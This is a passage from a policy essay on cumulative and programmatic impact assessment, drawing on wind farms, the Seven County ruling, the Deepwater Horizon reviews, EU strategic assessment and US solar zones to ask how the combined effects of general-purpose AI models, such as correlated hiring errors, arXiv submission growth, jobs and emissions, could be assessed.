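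### How assessors study the total

Cumulative assessors start with something people want to protect, such as the eagles, and look at everything that puts pressure on it, whereas project assessors start with the project. The handbook advises assessors to concentrate on a few effects that matter, since nobody can study every effect of every action.

The assessor then sets the area and period that the study will cover. The eagles' range is a better boundary than the county line, because birds from the next county may hit the same turbines. The area has to be small enough to study but large enough that the assessor doesn't miss half the wind farms. The period has to cover past losses and projects that other companies will probably build.

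The baseline should include past conditions. If the region had 600 eagles in 1980, an assessor who treats today's 300 as normal will overlook the loss of half the population. The next assessor might then treat 250 as normal.

To find a threshold, the assessor has to estimate how much more the eagles can withstand, for example from studies of chick survival. *CEA Principles and Steps*, a summary of the handbook's advice, similarly calls for judging each resource or community by its capacity to accommodate additional effects. If biologists can say only that the limit is between 10 and 20 deaths, the authority has to decide how cautious to be.

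Someone must then decide who has to cut back, and the assessor of a single farm can't make that choice for the other nine. The authority could refuse three of the ten farms, which would leave 14 deaths. It could require every farm to reduce its deaths by a quarter, to 1.5 on average, for a total of 15. It could also make the companies pay to mark the power line, if that would save at least five birds a year. Refusing the latest applicants is simplest, but it favors whoever applied first, even if a later site is better.

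### Why the studies are often thin

Since 1995, Canadian federal law has required project assessments to cover cumulative effects, but this leaves the work to a company that mainly wants approval for its own project. The company may have no access to its competitors' plans and little reason to pay for years of research on eagles. Assessing the project by itself and adding a short chapter on cumulative effects at the end is much easier.

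*Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* (Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues, 2026) examined assessments by the Bureau of Land Management in Alaska and Colorado. The assessors often considered cumulative effects but rarely gave their methods, the scope of the analysis or citations. They gave these details more often in the broader documents on which the site assessments relied. They consistently analyzed air quality in more detail than other subjects, perhaps because regulators already set numerical limits for air pollution and monitor it. The assessments all date from before 2020 and cover only two states, but other research describes similar problems. *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment* (Blakley) reviewed a decade of academic work and found that the concept of cumulative effects was still poorly understood in 2018.

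Many specialists would move the work from projects to regional or strategic assessments. That makes sense for the ten wind farms, since a regional planner can compare all the sites. But Gunn and Noble (2011), in *Conceptual and methodological challenges to integrating SEA and cumulative effects assessment*, interviewed international experts and found that assessors at this higher level defined cumulative effects weakly and added them up in very different ways, and that links to project assessments were limited or missing. A ministry studying the combined effects of AI could easily have the same problems unless it first decided what to count and who would use the results.

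### What US agencies must now consider

US law has meanwhile narrowed how far an agency must look beyond its own project. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about the Utah oil railway. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves railways, had estimated that the extra oil could cause greenhouse gas emissions of 0.04% to 0.1% of the world total (the higher figure is about what Ireland emits). The D.C. Circuit held that the Board should have studied the drilling and refining in more detail.

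The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five justices that a separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation" even if everyone can foresee it. He added that the Board had no authority over oil wells or refineries. He also told courts to defer to agencies on where to draw the line. In practice, the ruling distinguishes several kinds of effect:

| Effect | What the agency must do |
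|---|---|
| Erosion, air pollution and lost habitat from building and running the railway | Assess it if it is significant |
| Distant or later effects of the railway itself, such as run-off that harms fish miles away | Decide reasonably how far to follow them |
| New wells and refineries that the railway encourages | Nothing, though it may study them |
| A closely linked project, such as housing built beside a new ski resort at the same time | Decide reasonably whether the two are a single project |

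Distance alone therefore doesn't excuse an agency from considering a project's effects. Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven Counties Decision* (2025) also distinguishes a project's own remote effects from those of separate projects.

Lower courts have followed the ruling closely. The Ninth Circuit held that the Forest Service could assess a mine without assessing a separate housing development, according to Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026). ACOEL reports that the D.C. Circuit has applied the ruling to gas pipelines. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's review of dozens of decisions, found that agencies won more than 80% of them. Agencies also won most NEPA cases before the ruling, so that figure alone doesn't show how much the ruling changed.

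The law on cumulative effects is less clear. New oil wells would be a consequence of the railway, but a wind farm under review does not cause the neighbouring wind farm that kills eagles from the same population. WilmerHale's lawyers point out that the justices did not specifically address cumulative effects, and that agencies can still lose in court if they omit obviously adjacent projects or skip the analysis.

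Paterson (2026) argues in *After Cumulative Effects* that the ruling does deeper damage, undermining the old duty to count everyone's actions by replacing the question of what an action causes with that of what the agency regulates. Among other examples, he cites the 2014 review of the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which considered the pipeline's greenhouse gas emissions together with those of another pipeline. Agencies could now leave out such a study.

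His reading goes further than the opinion, but agencies may reach the same result in practice. The 2025 repeal of the NEPA rules removed the government-wide definition, and many agencies' new procedures do not expressly require a cumulative analysis. But an agency still has to decide whether an effect is significant, and it can hardly judge the significance of two eagle deaths without knowing how many other eagles are dying.

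One of the Court's additional reasons was that the Board could not choose what the trains would carry, because railways must carry any cargo on reasonable request. AI developers have more choice, though they might likewise describe themselves as carriers of other people's requests. A developer that offers a model through an interface can refuse customers, and one that plans to publish the weights can still decide not to.

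Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result on narrower grounds. They reasoned that the Board was not responsible for harm from the oil because it could not reject the railway over that harm. Under that test, a developer would have to consider the harms it could prevent, including many that its customers cause.

### Ten employers and one applicant

Shared errors are the clearest example of a cumulative effect that an assessment of one AI product would miss. Suppose a well-qualified applicant applies for ten jobs, and each employer's screening tool wrongly rejects such people 20% of the time. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is:

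0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001, or about one in ten million

If all ten employers use one model that makes the same mistakes everywhere, a qualified applicant has a 20% chance of being wrongly rejected by all of them. Among a million qualified applicants, independent tools would probably shut out nobody, while the shared model would shut out 200,000. In both cases, each employer assessing its own tool would find a 20% error rate, and the average applicant would get two wrongful rejections out of ten. The shared model, however, would give all the rejections to the same people.

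Real tools fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose the ten tools always make the same decision for 30% of applicants and decide independently for the rest. The chance that all ten wrongly reject an applicant is then almost exactly 0.3 × 20%, or 6%. That is still 60,000 people in a million, and the partial overlap between the tools accounts for nearly all of them.

The evidence shows that different models' errors overlap considerably. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance would produce a match a third of the time if a question had three equally tempting wrong answers. Models from the same company tended to be more alike, but larger and more accurate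 models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. An employer that switches to another supplier may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

The 60% figure can't be used directly in the hiring calculation. It measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, but the calculation depends on how often both are wrong about the same applicant. Some of the agreement among the best models may also come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. The CV task is closer to hiring, but the models tested are now more than a year old.

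*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial services for recognising images, speech and text. It found that every service got some of the same cases wrong, and that this happened more often than it would if the services failed independently. Individual services improved over three years, but the improvements rarely reduced the number of cases that all of them got wrong. A developer can therefore truthfully report progress even if its service has not improved for the people whom every service fails.

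The right baseline is how much human recruiters' errors overlap, since recruiters also share habits. If most of them distrust a five-year gap in a CV, the same parents and carers were already losing out at most employers. AI adds to the problem only if its errors overlap more than the recruiters' did, or affect different people. To find out, an assessor would need comparable records of human decisions, which employers that have already replaced their recruiters may no longer be able to supply.

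### More papers than moderators can check

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists can post papers on arXiv before a journal reviews them. Moderators check that submissions belong on the site. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI.

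Submissions would have grown anyway, because there are more researchers and many of them now study AI. How much of the doubling AI caused depends on how fast that growth would have been. Suppose there were 20,000 submissions in September 2024 and 40,000 two years later. If submissions would otherwise have grown by 10% a year, they would have reached 24,200, and AI could account for up to 79% of the increase. With growth of 25% a year, they would have reached 31,250, and AI could account for at most 44%.

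*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives another way to estimate the effect. It used signs of AI in the writing to identify scientists who had adopted it, and found that they then posted roughly a third more papers on arXiv. If every author had increased their output by the same proportion, on top of 10% annual growth, the September total would have been about 32,000, well short of 40,000. Newer models can do much more of the work, so their effect is probably larger. Some papers may also come from first-time authors.

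A paper with little substance does little harm by itself, but many of them can create a harmful backlog, because authors can now write papers much faster while moderators still have to check them all. If moderators can check 1,500 papers a day and receive 1,400, nearly every paper is posted on time. If submissions rise by 14%, to 1,600 a day, the backlog grows by 100 papers a day until somebody adds staff, lowers the standard or turns papers away.

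Nobody was in a good position to assess this beforehand. A developer could see how many of its customers asked for help with scientific papers, but not which drafts they submitted or what its rivals' customers were doing. The moderators could count the papers but could not reliably tell how people had written them. A developer could still have predicted the direction of the effect from the model's abilities. It knew that the model would make writing much less work, and it could have asked who would have to read the results. Developers can ask the same question about courts, journals and grant offices.

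The limit on papers is one way to divide responsibility. It applies equally to everyone, so a careful researcher with three good results has to wait, while a thousand newcomers can each submit two thin papers. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). One month of submissions is too little to judge the limit by, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

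### Jobs that nobody advertises

Effects on employment are harder to add up because gains and losses fall on different people. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The bank believes AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above their earlier trend.

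Subtracting one number from the other and reporting a gain of 111,000 jobs would be misleading, because a designer in Boston can't easily become an electrician in Texas, and much of the construction work will end when the buildings are finished. The layoff count is also unreliable. A company may blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, or avoid mentioning AI because customers dislike it. Over 42 months the count averages about 5,000 layoffs a month, a small share of the well over a million layoffs in an ordinary month.

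Companies can use AI to avoid hiring, so counting layoffs may miss some of its effect on employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large US payroll company, to study employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Other causes, such as earlier overhiring in technology, are hard to rule out completely. No developer could have found this pattern in its own records, because jobs that companies never advertise don't appear in a chatbot's logs.

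A profession could also cross a threshold without anyone intending it. Suppose 3,000 accountants retire each year and firms take on 4,000 trainees. If 2,000 firms each take on one fewer trainee because of AI, only 2,000 people enter the profession. Each firm saves a salary and can still hope to hire experienced accountants trained elsewhere, but ten years later there may be too few of them. However, if AI can do experienced accountants' work by then, the country may not need 3,000 replacements a year. The threshold therefore depends on how fast the technology improves, which makes it much less stable than the eagles' breeding rate.

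### What one developer can measure

Emissions are the easiest AI effect to add up, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever releases it. A developer can measure the electricity its own models use, but its figures still leave out a good deal. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) argue in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that many environmental risks come from how people build AI into industries such as farming and oil production, rather than from the computers themselves. They also describe rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads to more use. If a new model needs half the energy per request but people make three times as many requests, total energy use rises by 50%.

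The report recommends that developers complete standardised assessments of these wider risks before releasing a model. It draws on a selective literature review and six interviews, so it is better evidence of how such harms could arise than of how large they are. It also recommends keeping AI within planetary boundaries, the limits of what the Earth's natural systems can withstand. Such a limit would apply to total emissions from all sources, so a government would still have to decide how much to allocate to AI and how to divide that amount among developers.

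Other effects have no common unit like the tonne, and developers can measure less of them:

| Effect | What one developer can measure | What needs pooled data | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | How often its model and its rivals' models fail the same test cases | Which people several employers, banks or hospitals have turned away | The share of qualified people whom everyone rejected before AI |
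| Volume | How often its customers write papers, complaints or applications | How many arrive, and how long people take to check them | The number that staff can check properly |
| Jobs | Which tasks its customers give to the model | Hiring and pay across firms, by age and occupation | Mostly a political choice, such as a minimum number of trainees |
| Emissions | Electricity and hardware for its own models | Totals for all developers, and changes in other industries | AI's share of a national or global limit |

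Records on shared errors would be the hardest of the missing data to collect, because someone would have to link each applicant's results across many employers, which would itself create a privacy risk. Researchers could learn much of the same by sending identical invented CVs to many employers' tools, though employers might object and the invented applicants might not resemble real ones.

A developer can take two steps without waiting for others and without knowing who will use its model. It could test its model and its main rivals on the same 10,000 CVs and publish how many qualified applicants every model rejects. It could also tell arXiv, journals and courts when it expects a new model to make their kind of document much easier to produce.

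A single developer can measure its contribution to the total more easily than it can reduce the total. If its model helped to write 10% of the thin papers submitted to arXiv, and the developer halved the number of those papers, moderators would receive 5% fewer thin papers, provided that no authors switched to another model.

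## How well has programmatic assessment worked in practice?

US officials had assessed oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico as a whole programme, and then in three narrower steps, before the worst oil spill in the country's history. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and oil began to leak from BP's Macondo well, almost 5,000 feet below the surface. About 4.1 million barrels had entered the Gulf by the time engineers capped the well in mid-July.

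The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) traces how the Minerals Management Service, then in charge of offshore drilling, had reviewed the well. The council sought ways to improve later reviews and did not judge whether any particular document was adequate. On paper, the agency had followed the textbook approach of starting with a broad study and drawing on it in each narrower one.

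### Five reviews and one well

The earliest relevant document is a May 2000 assessment of deepwater drilling. In it, the Service's staff described how hard it would be to stop a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas from a well. Few rigs could work at such depths, and regaining control might take 60 to 120 days. They wanted more research on what a deepwater blowout would do and where the oil would go, and proposed evaluating extra measures to prevent and contain spills. In its decision document, the Service forwarded the research ideas to its study programmes, but concluded that an underwater release was "a very low-probability event" and that none of the missing information was critical enough to hold up drilling.

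In April 2007 the Service finished an environmental impact statement on its five-year leasing programme for all US waters. According to Alexander (2011) in *The 2010 Oil Spill*, a Congressional Research Service report, the Service used past spills to decide what size of spill to study. The Service assumed there would be four large platform spills of about 1,500 barrels each in the Gulf over 40 years.

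The Service finished a second statement the same month, on 11 lease sales in the western and central Gulf, in which it modelled a slick of 4,600 barrels. The council writes that the Service also reached conclusions about spills of more than 10,000 barrels, but Alexander found that it estimated how likely those spills were without analysing their effects.

A much worse spill had already happened in the Gulf of Mexico. In 1979 a Mexican well, Ixtoc I, blew out and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months. The Service discussed Ixtoc when it described how oil harms turtles and birds, but left it out when calculating spill risk because it had happened outside US waters.

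Both 2007 statements also cited a Norwegian experiment on deepwater releases, so the Service had not entirely ignored the research requests of 2000. The Service concluded from the experiment that the oil would surface near the well, where crews could use their normal methods. But the experiment took place in 844 metres of water, and the Macondo well was in about 1,520 metres. The council lists several other studies published after 2000 that neither statement used. The proposal to evaluate extra containment measures does not appear in any of the later documents.

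In October 2007 the Service wrote a shorter assessment for Lease Sale 206, which included the Macondo block. It ended in a "finding of no new significant impact", meaning that nothing important had changed since April. According to Alexander, the assessment covered oil spills in more general terms than either statement it relied on.

BP then submitted its drilling plan, and in spring 2009 the Service approved it under a categorical exclusion from the 1980s, even though the exclusion did not cover "relatively untested deepwater" or "new or unusual technology". The reviewers checked for shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries but did not analyse a possible spill at the site, because the earlier documents had dealt with spills.

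BP's plan included a worst-case spill of 162,000 barrels a day. Staff in another part of the Service compared that figure with BP's claim that it could handle 300,000 barrels a day. Neither figure appeared in the environmental documents.

| Document | Date | Oil spill considered |
|---|---|---|
| Programme statement | April 2007 | 1,500 barrels from a platform |
| Lease-sale statement | April 2007 | 4,600 barrels in the model |
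| Finding for Lease Sale 206 | October 2007 | No new analysis |
| Exclusion for the drilling plan | Spring 2009 | No analysis for the site |
| BP's drilling plan | 2009 | 162,000 barrels a day |

At BP's worst-case rate, the well would have released the modelled 4,600 barrels in about 41 minutes. The Service also had its own estimate from 2000 of how long a blowout might last. Multiplying the two gives:

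162,000 × 60 days = 9.7 million barrels

162,000 × 120 days = 19.4 million barrels

The well leaked for about 12 weeks, at up to 62,000 barrels a day. It released 4.9 million barrels of oil, some of which BP captured before it reached the Gulf. The multiplication would therefore have overestimated the spill by a factor of two to four. The Service's modelled figure was too low by a factor of about a thousand.

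A better assessment might not have prevented the explosion, since the Service could have published a forecast of 10 million barrels and still approved the plan. But such a forecast would have given officials a strong reason to ask BP how it would close a well at that depth.

### Questions left for a later stage

The courts gave the Service some support for leaving details until later. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit refused to hear a complaint about the environmental review of the five-year programme because the government had not yet committed itself irreversibly. The court suggested that the leasing stage would be the right time to object. In an earlier case about Alaska, the Ninth Circuit wrote that at the leasing stage it was "least troubled by what may seem to be incomplete or speculative data", because later reviews would fill the gaps.

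Both rulings are reasonable if somebody does a later review. For the Macondo well, the next review after leasing was of the drilling plan, but the Service had already excluded such plans from further study. The law gave the Service only 30 days to decide on each plan, which is too short for a full statement. That may have been long enough for a brief assessment, since the Service wrote brief assessments for drilling plans in other regions, such as the Arctic.

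After the spill, the agency stopped using the exclusion while it reviewed its rules, and began requiring companies to submit blowout and worst-case scenarios with their plans. The council also told it to track every promise of mitigation from the programme statement downward. Staff had relied on such promises to conclude that effects on tourism, fisheries and endangered species would be acceptable, but often left the promises out of the documents for particular leases and sites. The council said the agency did enforce the promises, so the problem may have been partly poor record-keeping.

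The same thing happens in less dramatic cases, as with the Irish project reports that adopted few of the mitigation measures in the higher-level plans. General-purpose models would make the problem worse. BP needed a permit to drill, so an official could have asked about a blowout at that last stage. Most people who build on a model need no permit, so a question that the model's developer leaves to "later assessment" may never be examined.

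### Documents that go out of date

The exclusion for drilling plans predated most deepwater drilling. When the Service issued its list of exclusions in 1986, companies had drilled at least 330 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. By 2010 they had drilled 3,754. The technology also changed substantially in the 1990s.

In 2023, Congress addressed part of this problem by adding a section to Title 42 of the U.S. Code. It lets an agency rely on the analysis in a programmatic document for five years without reviewing it again, unless there are "substantial new circumstances or information" about how significant the harm could be. After five years, the agency can still use the analysis if it re-examines it and the assumptions behind it. The rule applies only to documents that people could have challenged in court.

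The rule gives agencies a date to plan around and probably encourages them to write programmatic documents, since they know how long the documents will be useful. But it would not have helped with the Macondo well. The 2007 statements were only two years old when the Service approved BP's plan, and their main fault, assuming a tiny spill, had been there from the start. The exclusion was more than 20 years old, but the five-year rule does not cover exclusions.

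Documents about general-purpose models would become outdated much faster. A new model usually has new abilities, so the exception for new circumstances would apply almost constantly, and the five-year promise would rarely hold.

### How long statements take

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements. For those that agencies finished between 2019 and 2024, the median time from public notice to final statement was 2.8 years. Guillén (2026), in *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*, calls this figure an average, but the difference matters because a few statements take far longer than the rest. Fifteen statements in the sample took between 13 and 14 years.

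The median time agencies took fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, and the share of reviews finished in two years or less rose from 24% to 41%. The council could not separate working time from pauses, which may occur when a company changes its project or Congress withholds money. It also estimates that about 99% of NEPA reviews are exclusions or shorter assessments, so these figures cover only the few, unusually difficult reviews that remain.

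The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) found that the statements averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447, without appendices. Only 7% had 150 pages or fewer, but the page counts included cover sheets and other material that doesn't count toward the official limit. For 2018 the council counted the main text separately and found that 19% met the limit.

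Neither report separates programmatic statements from the others, but some of the longest were programmatic. The First Responder Network Authority, which was planning a national communications network for emergency services, produced four regional statements averaging 5,654 pages. The average across all 656 statements was 661 pages, and it would be about 630 without those four. The Authority did not yet know where most of the equipment would go, much as AI developers may not know how their models will be used. Its statements were long because they described everything that might be affected across a whole region.

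European assessments seem to be quicker. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Directive 2001/42/EC on the assessment of the effects* (2019) gives an average of two to nine months for preparing the environmental report on a plan. The comparison overstates Europe's advantage, because the American figures also include public comment and revision, and because many of the European plans are small local ones. The evaluation also describes assessors writing long, over-detailed reports to avoid being accused of omitting something, which is common in America too. The Commission concluded that better scoping would make the process much more efficient.

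Slow assessment would do more damage with general-purpose models. A developer that releases a new model every four months would release eight in the time it takes to finish a typical US environmental impact statement. But many tests of a model take only days or weeks, and the developer can run them at any time of year, whereas an environmental survey may have to wait for a particular season, such as when birds migrate. The slow parts would be finding out how people use the model and consulting them.

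### Arriving after the choice

The Commission's evaluation examines how the EU's directive on strategic assessment worked up to 2018. It draws on 249 replies to a public questionnaire, 76 replies to a more detailed one for officials and specialists, interviews in 11 countries and a review of published research. One complaint it reports is that assessment often begins too late, after politicians have agreed on the plan, so assessors compare alternatives that nobody intends to adopt.

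The directive partly prevented this by moving assessment from the project to the plan. But ministers can settle the main points of a plan before drafting begins, and some high-level strategies are never assessed because it is unclear whether they "set the framework" for projects.

An assessment that starts on time can run alongside the planning without delaying it much. The evaluation found that when plans were late, the cause was often poor coordination between planners and assessors, or politics unrelated to the assessment.

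An AI developer faces the same temptation for the same reason, because it has usually spent most of the money before anyone outside can see the model. But findings that come too late for one model can still influence the next, because the developer starts on another within months, whereas a region may adopt a wind plan only once in ten years.

### Nobody checks the predictions

EU governments must monitor the significant effects of the plans they adopt. In a 2016 study, many could not say how often they did so, and it was unclear whether they acted when they found unexpected harm. According to the Commission, assessment often seems to stop once the authority has adopted the plan. Basic records are missing too. The number of strategic assessments that countries reported ranged from about five a year to 2,700, partly because only some count local plans.

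Ireland has reviewed its own practice twice, which is more than most countries seem to have done. *Second Review of Strategic Environmental Assessment Effectiveness in Ireland* (González, Therivel and colleagues, 2020) found progress since the first review in 2012, but shortcomings remained in reporting, public engagement and monitoring. The researchers also wrote step-by-step guidance on monitoring. It is a bad sign that authorities still needed such guidance 16 years after the directive took effect.

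One reason is that monitoring costs money after people have lost interest. An authority also creates a problem for itself if it finds more dead eagles than it predicted. And the effects of a broad plan are hard to distinguish from other changes in a region over ten years.

Monitoring could be much better than this for a model that stays on the developer's computers, because software can easily count kinds of use every day, though the developer would still see requests rather than their consequences. If the model's weights are published, monitoring would be worse than for almost any regional plan.

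### Influence on decisions

The hardest thing to establish is whether assessments change what authorities do. In the Commission's evaluation, about 96% of respondents to the detailed questionnaire and about 70% of respondents to the public one thought that strategic assessment had influenced the content of plans. More than 80% of the public respondents thought it had improved how authorities prepare plans.

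These numbers should be discounted somewhat, because many of the respondents carry out or supervise assessments for a living. Of the 76 people or bodies who answered the detailed questionnaire, 35 were national environmental authorities or assessment bodies, 16 were practitioners or academics, 22 were authorities that write plans, and three were environmental groups. The Commission acknowledges a moderate bias towards people with an environmental outlook, and accepts that nobody can know what Europe's environment would be like without the directive.

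The criticisms are more persuasive because they came partly from the same people. Many practitioners, academics, and local and regional planners said that assessment affects the final plan less than it should. They explained that planning is political and that economic or social interests often prevail. The Commission found evidence that authorities in some countries had disregarded the assessment. According to the evaluation, it is also not uncommon for the people who wrote a plan to assess it themselves.

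Some governments have given the findings more force. In at least ten EU countries, the environmental authority's decision after an assessment binds the authority that writes the plan. In others, the environmental authority can demand an explanation if the planners ignore its opinion. The evaluation does not compare plans in the two groups of countries, so it does not show whether binding decisions make a difference.

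Influence also depends on the kind of plan. Respondents considered assessment most effective for local plans, which specify what will go where, and less effective for national strategies, whose effects are harder to trace. Some disagreed, arguing that a national strategy leaves more room to change course. Perhaps assessors have the most to offer on national strategies but rarely deliver it.

Programmatic assessment would probably have less influence on plans for general-purpose models. A developer's plan for its next few models is about as abstract as a national strategy, and the company can keep it secret. The company would also assess its own plan, decide what to do about the findings, and lose sales if it acted on them. There is no equivalent of an environmental authority to ask the company to explain its decisions. A health ministry's plan to use models in hospitals would be closer to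 the usual case, because ministries are used to answering to parliaments and other departments.

### Better sites and faster permits

Despite the complaints, the Commission found clear evidence that strategic assessment had influenced where developers put projects and how they designed them, especially under detailed local plans. Assessment had worked best for wildlife and water, for which assessors have established methods and plenty of data, and less well for climate and human health.

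Participants also thought the costs reasonable, although some small municipalities found even modest sums hard to afford. Costs ranged from €2,000–3,000 for some plans to several hundred thousand euros for others. In the public questionnaire, 125 of the 249 respondents said the benefits exceeded the costs. Only five of them said that assessing a plan can prevent conflict over later projects and speed up their approval, but the claim is plausible, and the American solar zones offer a partial test of it.

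Around 2008, companies were applying to build large solar power stations on federal desert land, and the Bureau of Land Management was reviewing each application from scratch. The Bureau and the Department of Energy spent about four years on a programmatic impact statement for six south-western states. The resulting plan, adopted in October 2012, created 17 solar energy zones covering about 285,000 acres. The Bureau chose places with strong sunlight and relatively few conflicts over wildlife or historic sites. It closed about 79 million acres to large solar projects and allowed applications on another 19 million, with more scrutiny than in the zones.

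The best-known result comes from the Dry Lake zone near Las Vegas. The Bureau auctioned land there in June 2014 and a year later approved three projects with a combined capacity of about 440 megawatts. The Interior Department said the reviews took about ten months, less than half as long as under the old system. The Bureau could use environmental assessments, the middle level of review, because the programmatic statement had already covered much of the necessary analysis.

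The lighter review probably explains most of the time saved. The U.S. Department of Transportation's environmental assessments from 2021 to 2023 averaged 9.6 months, according to the Council on Environmental Quality, so ten months is ordinary for a review at that level. The four years of earlier work made the lighter review possible, but that work was worthwhile only if enough projects used the zones. Demand was uneven, and no company bid when the Bureau held its first auction of land in the Colorado zones in October 2013.

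Dry Lake is also close to a large city and existing power lines, so its projects might have been quick to approve under any system. Three projects in one zone are enough to show that a programmatic assessment can speed up permits, but not how often it does. The plan also kept solar companies off large areas of sensitive land, and that benefit does not depend on how many projects the zones attracted.

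The European Union has since gone further. A 2023 revision of its renewable energy directive required governments to designate "acceleration areas" for wind, solar or other renewable power by February 2026, after a strategic assessment of the plan. Within these areas, a project that follows the plan's mitigation rules normally needs no environmental impact assessment of its own, though officials still screen it for serious effects that the plan's assessors missed. It is too early to say how well this works. It will depend heavily on the screening, because the exemption relies on the same assumption the Minerals Management Service made, that earlier reviews had already covered the important effects.

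The Macondo reviews did some things well. Staff knew where the shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries were, and had a list of more than 120 standard measures for protecting such places and avoiding other familiar problems. Programmatic assessment seems to work well when the harm is familiar and assessors can draw it on a map, and much less well when it is rare and enormous. The harms of general-purpose models can't be mapped this way, but some of the models' uses are familiar and repetitive, such as drafting discharge letters, and a single study for all hospitals could save each of them a good deal of work. The solar record gives little reason to expect the same for uses nobody has seen before.

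### Changing the rules

American officials and legislators have focused on speed and scope. An executive order in January 2025 required the Council on Environmental Quality to propose withdrawing its government-wide NEPA regulations. The withdrawal took effect that April, and the council confirmed it in a final rule in January 2026. By then, individual agencies had begun replacing their own procedures.

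Harvard EELP's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately*, a tracker kept by the university's Environmental and Energy Law Program, lists what seven departments and agencies did in July 2025. In general, the new procedures:

- allow agencies to exclude more projects from review;
- give the public fewer chances to comment, and make it optional to publish a draft statement;
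- narrow the effects that agencies must study;
- encourage faster "emergency" reviews for certain projects; and
- bar agencies from doing new research to complete a review.

Several agencies also moved most of their procedures from binding regulations into guidance. The Department of the Interior, which is responsible for offshore drilling, did so because it can change a handbook more quickly than a regulation, according to its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It kept its rules on exclusions in regulation, and now lets officials combine several exclusions to cover one project or use another agency's.

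Interior also shortened its list of "extraordinary circumstances", which prevent officials from using an exclusion. It removed the item on highly controversial effects, because people had misread it as covering any controversy about a project. It kept the item on effects that are highly uncertain and potentially significant, or that involve unknown risks. A drilling plan like BP's should therefore still get a closer look if officials recognise the uncertainty, although similar exceptions to the exclusion made no difference in 2009.

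Other changes are still under way. The Department of Agriculture finalized its new rules in April 2026. In June, Guillén reports, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to adopt the two-year and 150-page limits Congress set in 2023, and to leave out the effects of other people's projects, in line with the *Seven County* ruling. It argued that officials and the public could review shorter documents more quickly. A 2025 law also lets companies pay a fee for a faster review. If the act the president signed on 3 December 2026 kept the September bill's 180-day deadline, agencies will have to revise their procedures again by about June 2027.

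Reviews will probably get shorter and faster, but it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to the new rules. The median time had already fallen by more than a year between 2019 and 2024, before the council withdrew its regulations. Faster reviews would not fix the other weaknesses. More exclusions make it more likely that a question will be deferred to a stage that has no assessment. None of the changes on the Harvard list would make agencies check their predictions afterwards.

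The bar on new research would be especially damaging in AI assessments. An assessor of a wind farm can often rely on published studies of birds, but there are no published studies of a model that hasn't been built yet, so an assessor who couldn't run new tests would have almost nothing to report.

The European Union is also trying to speed up assessment. The Commission proposed a regulation in December 2025, which can become law only if the European Parliament and the national governments agree on a text. The Commission's own evaluation, which was broadly favourable, gives some reason to doubt how much time a faster procedure would save. *EC REFIT Evaluation of the SEA Directive*, by Ireland's EPA, summarises the verdict as "fit for purpose". The consultants' *Study to support the REFIT evaluation of Directive 2001/42/EC* (2019) recommended clarifying which plans need an assessment, taking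 a more strategic approach to scoping, and spreading good practice. Clearer coverage and better scoping could save time without removing anything useful from the assessment, but a deadline would not help with a plan that is late because ministers cannot agree on it.

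## Who could assess general-purpose models strategically?

No public body has a duty to assess general-purpose models as a whole, as the Minerals Management Service had to assess offshore drilling. Several organisations already do part of this work, but they differ considerably in what information they can get and whether anyone has to respond to their findings.

### Reports that nobody has to act on

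The broadest assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. According to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel, the British government supplied the secretariat, and independent experts had full control over the content. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

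The interim edition covered only general-purpose AI, and it went well beyond single uses to subjects that a strategic assessment would have to cover, including jobs, the environment, privacy and dependence on a few companies. But the writers were summarising existing research. They could not make a developer hand over data, and they were not comparing the options for any particular decision. Their report is most useful as a starting point, because a ministry's assessors can cite it on questions such as whether models help hackers, instead of arguing them again.

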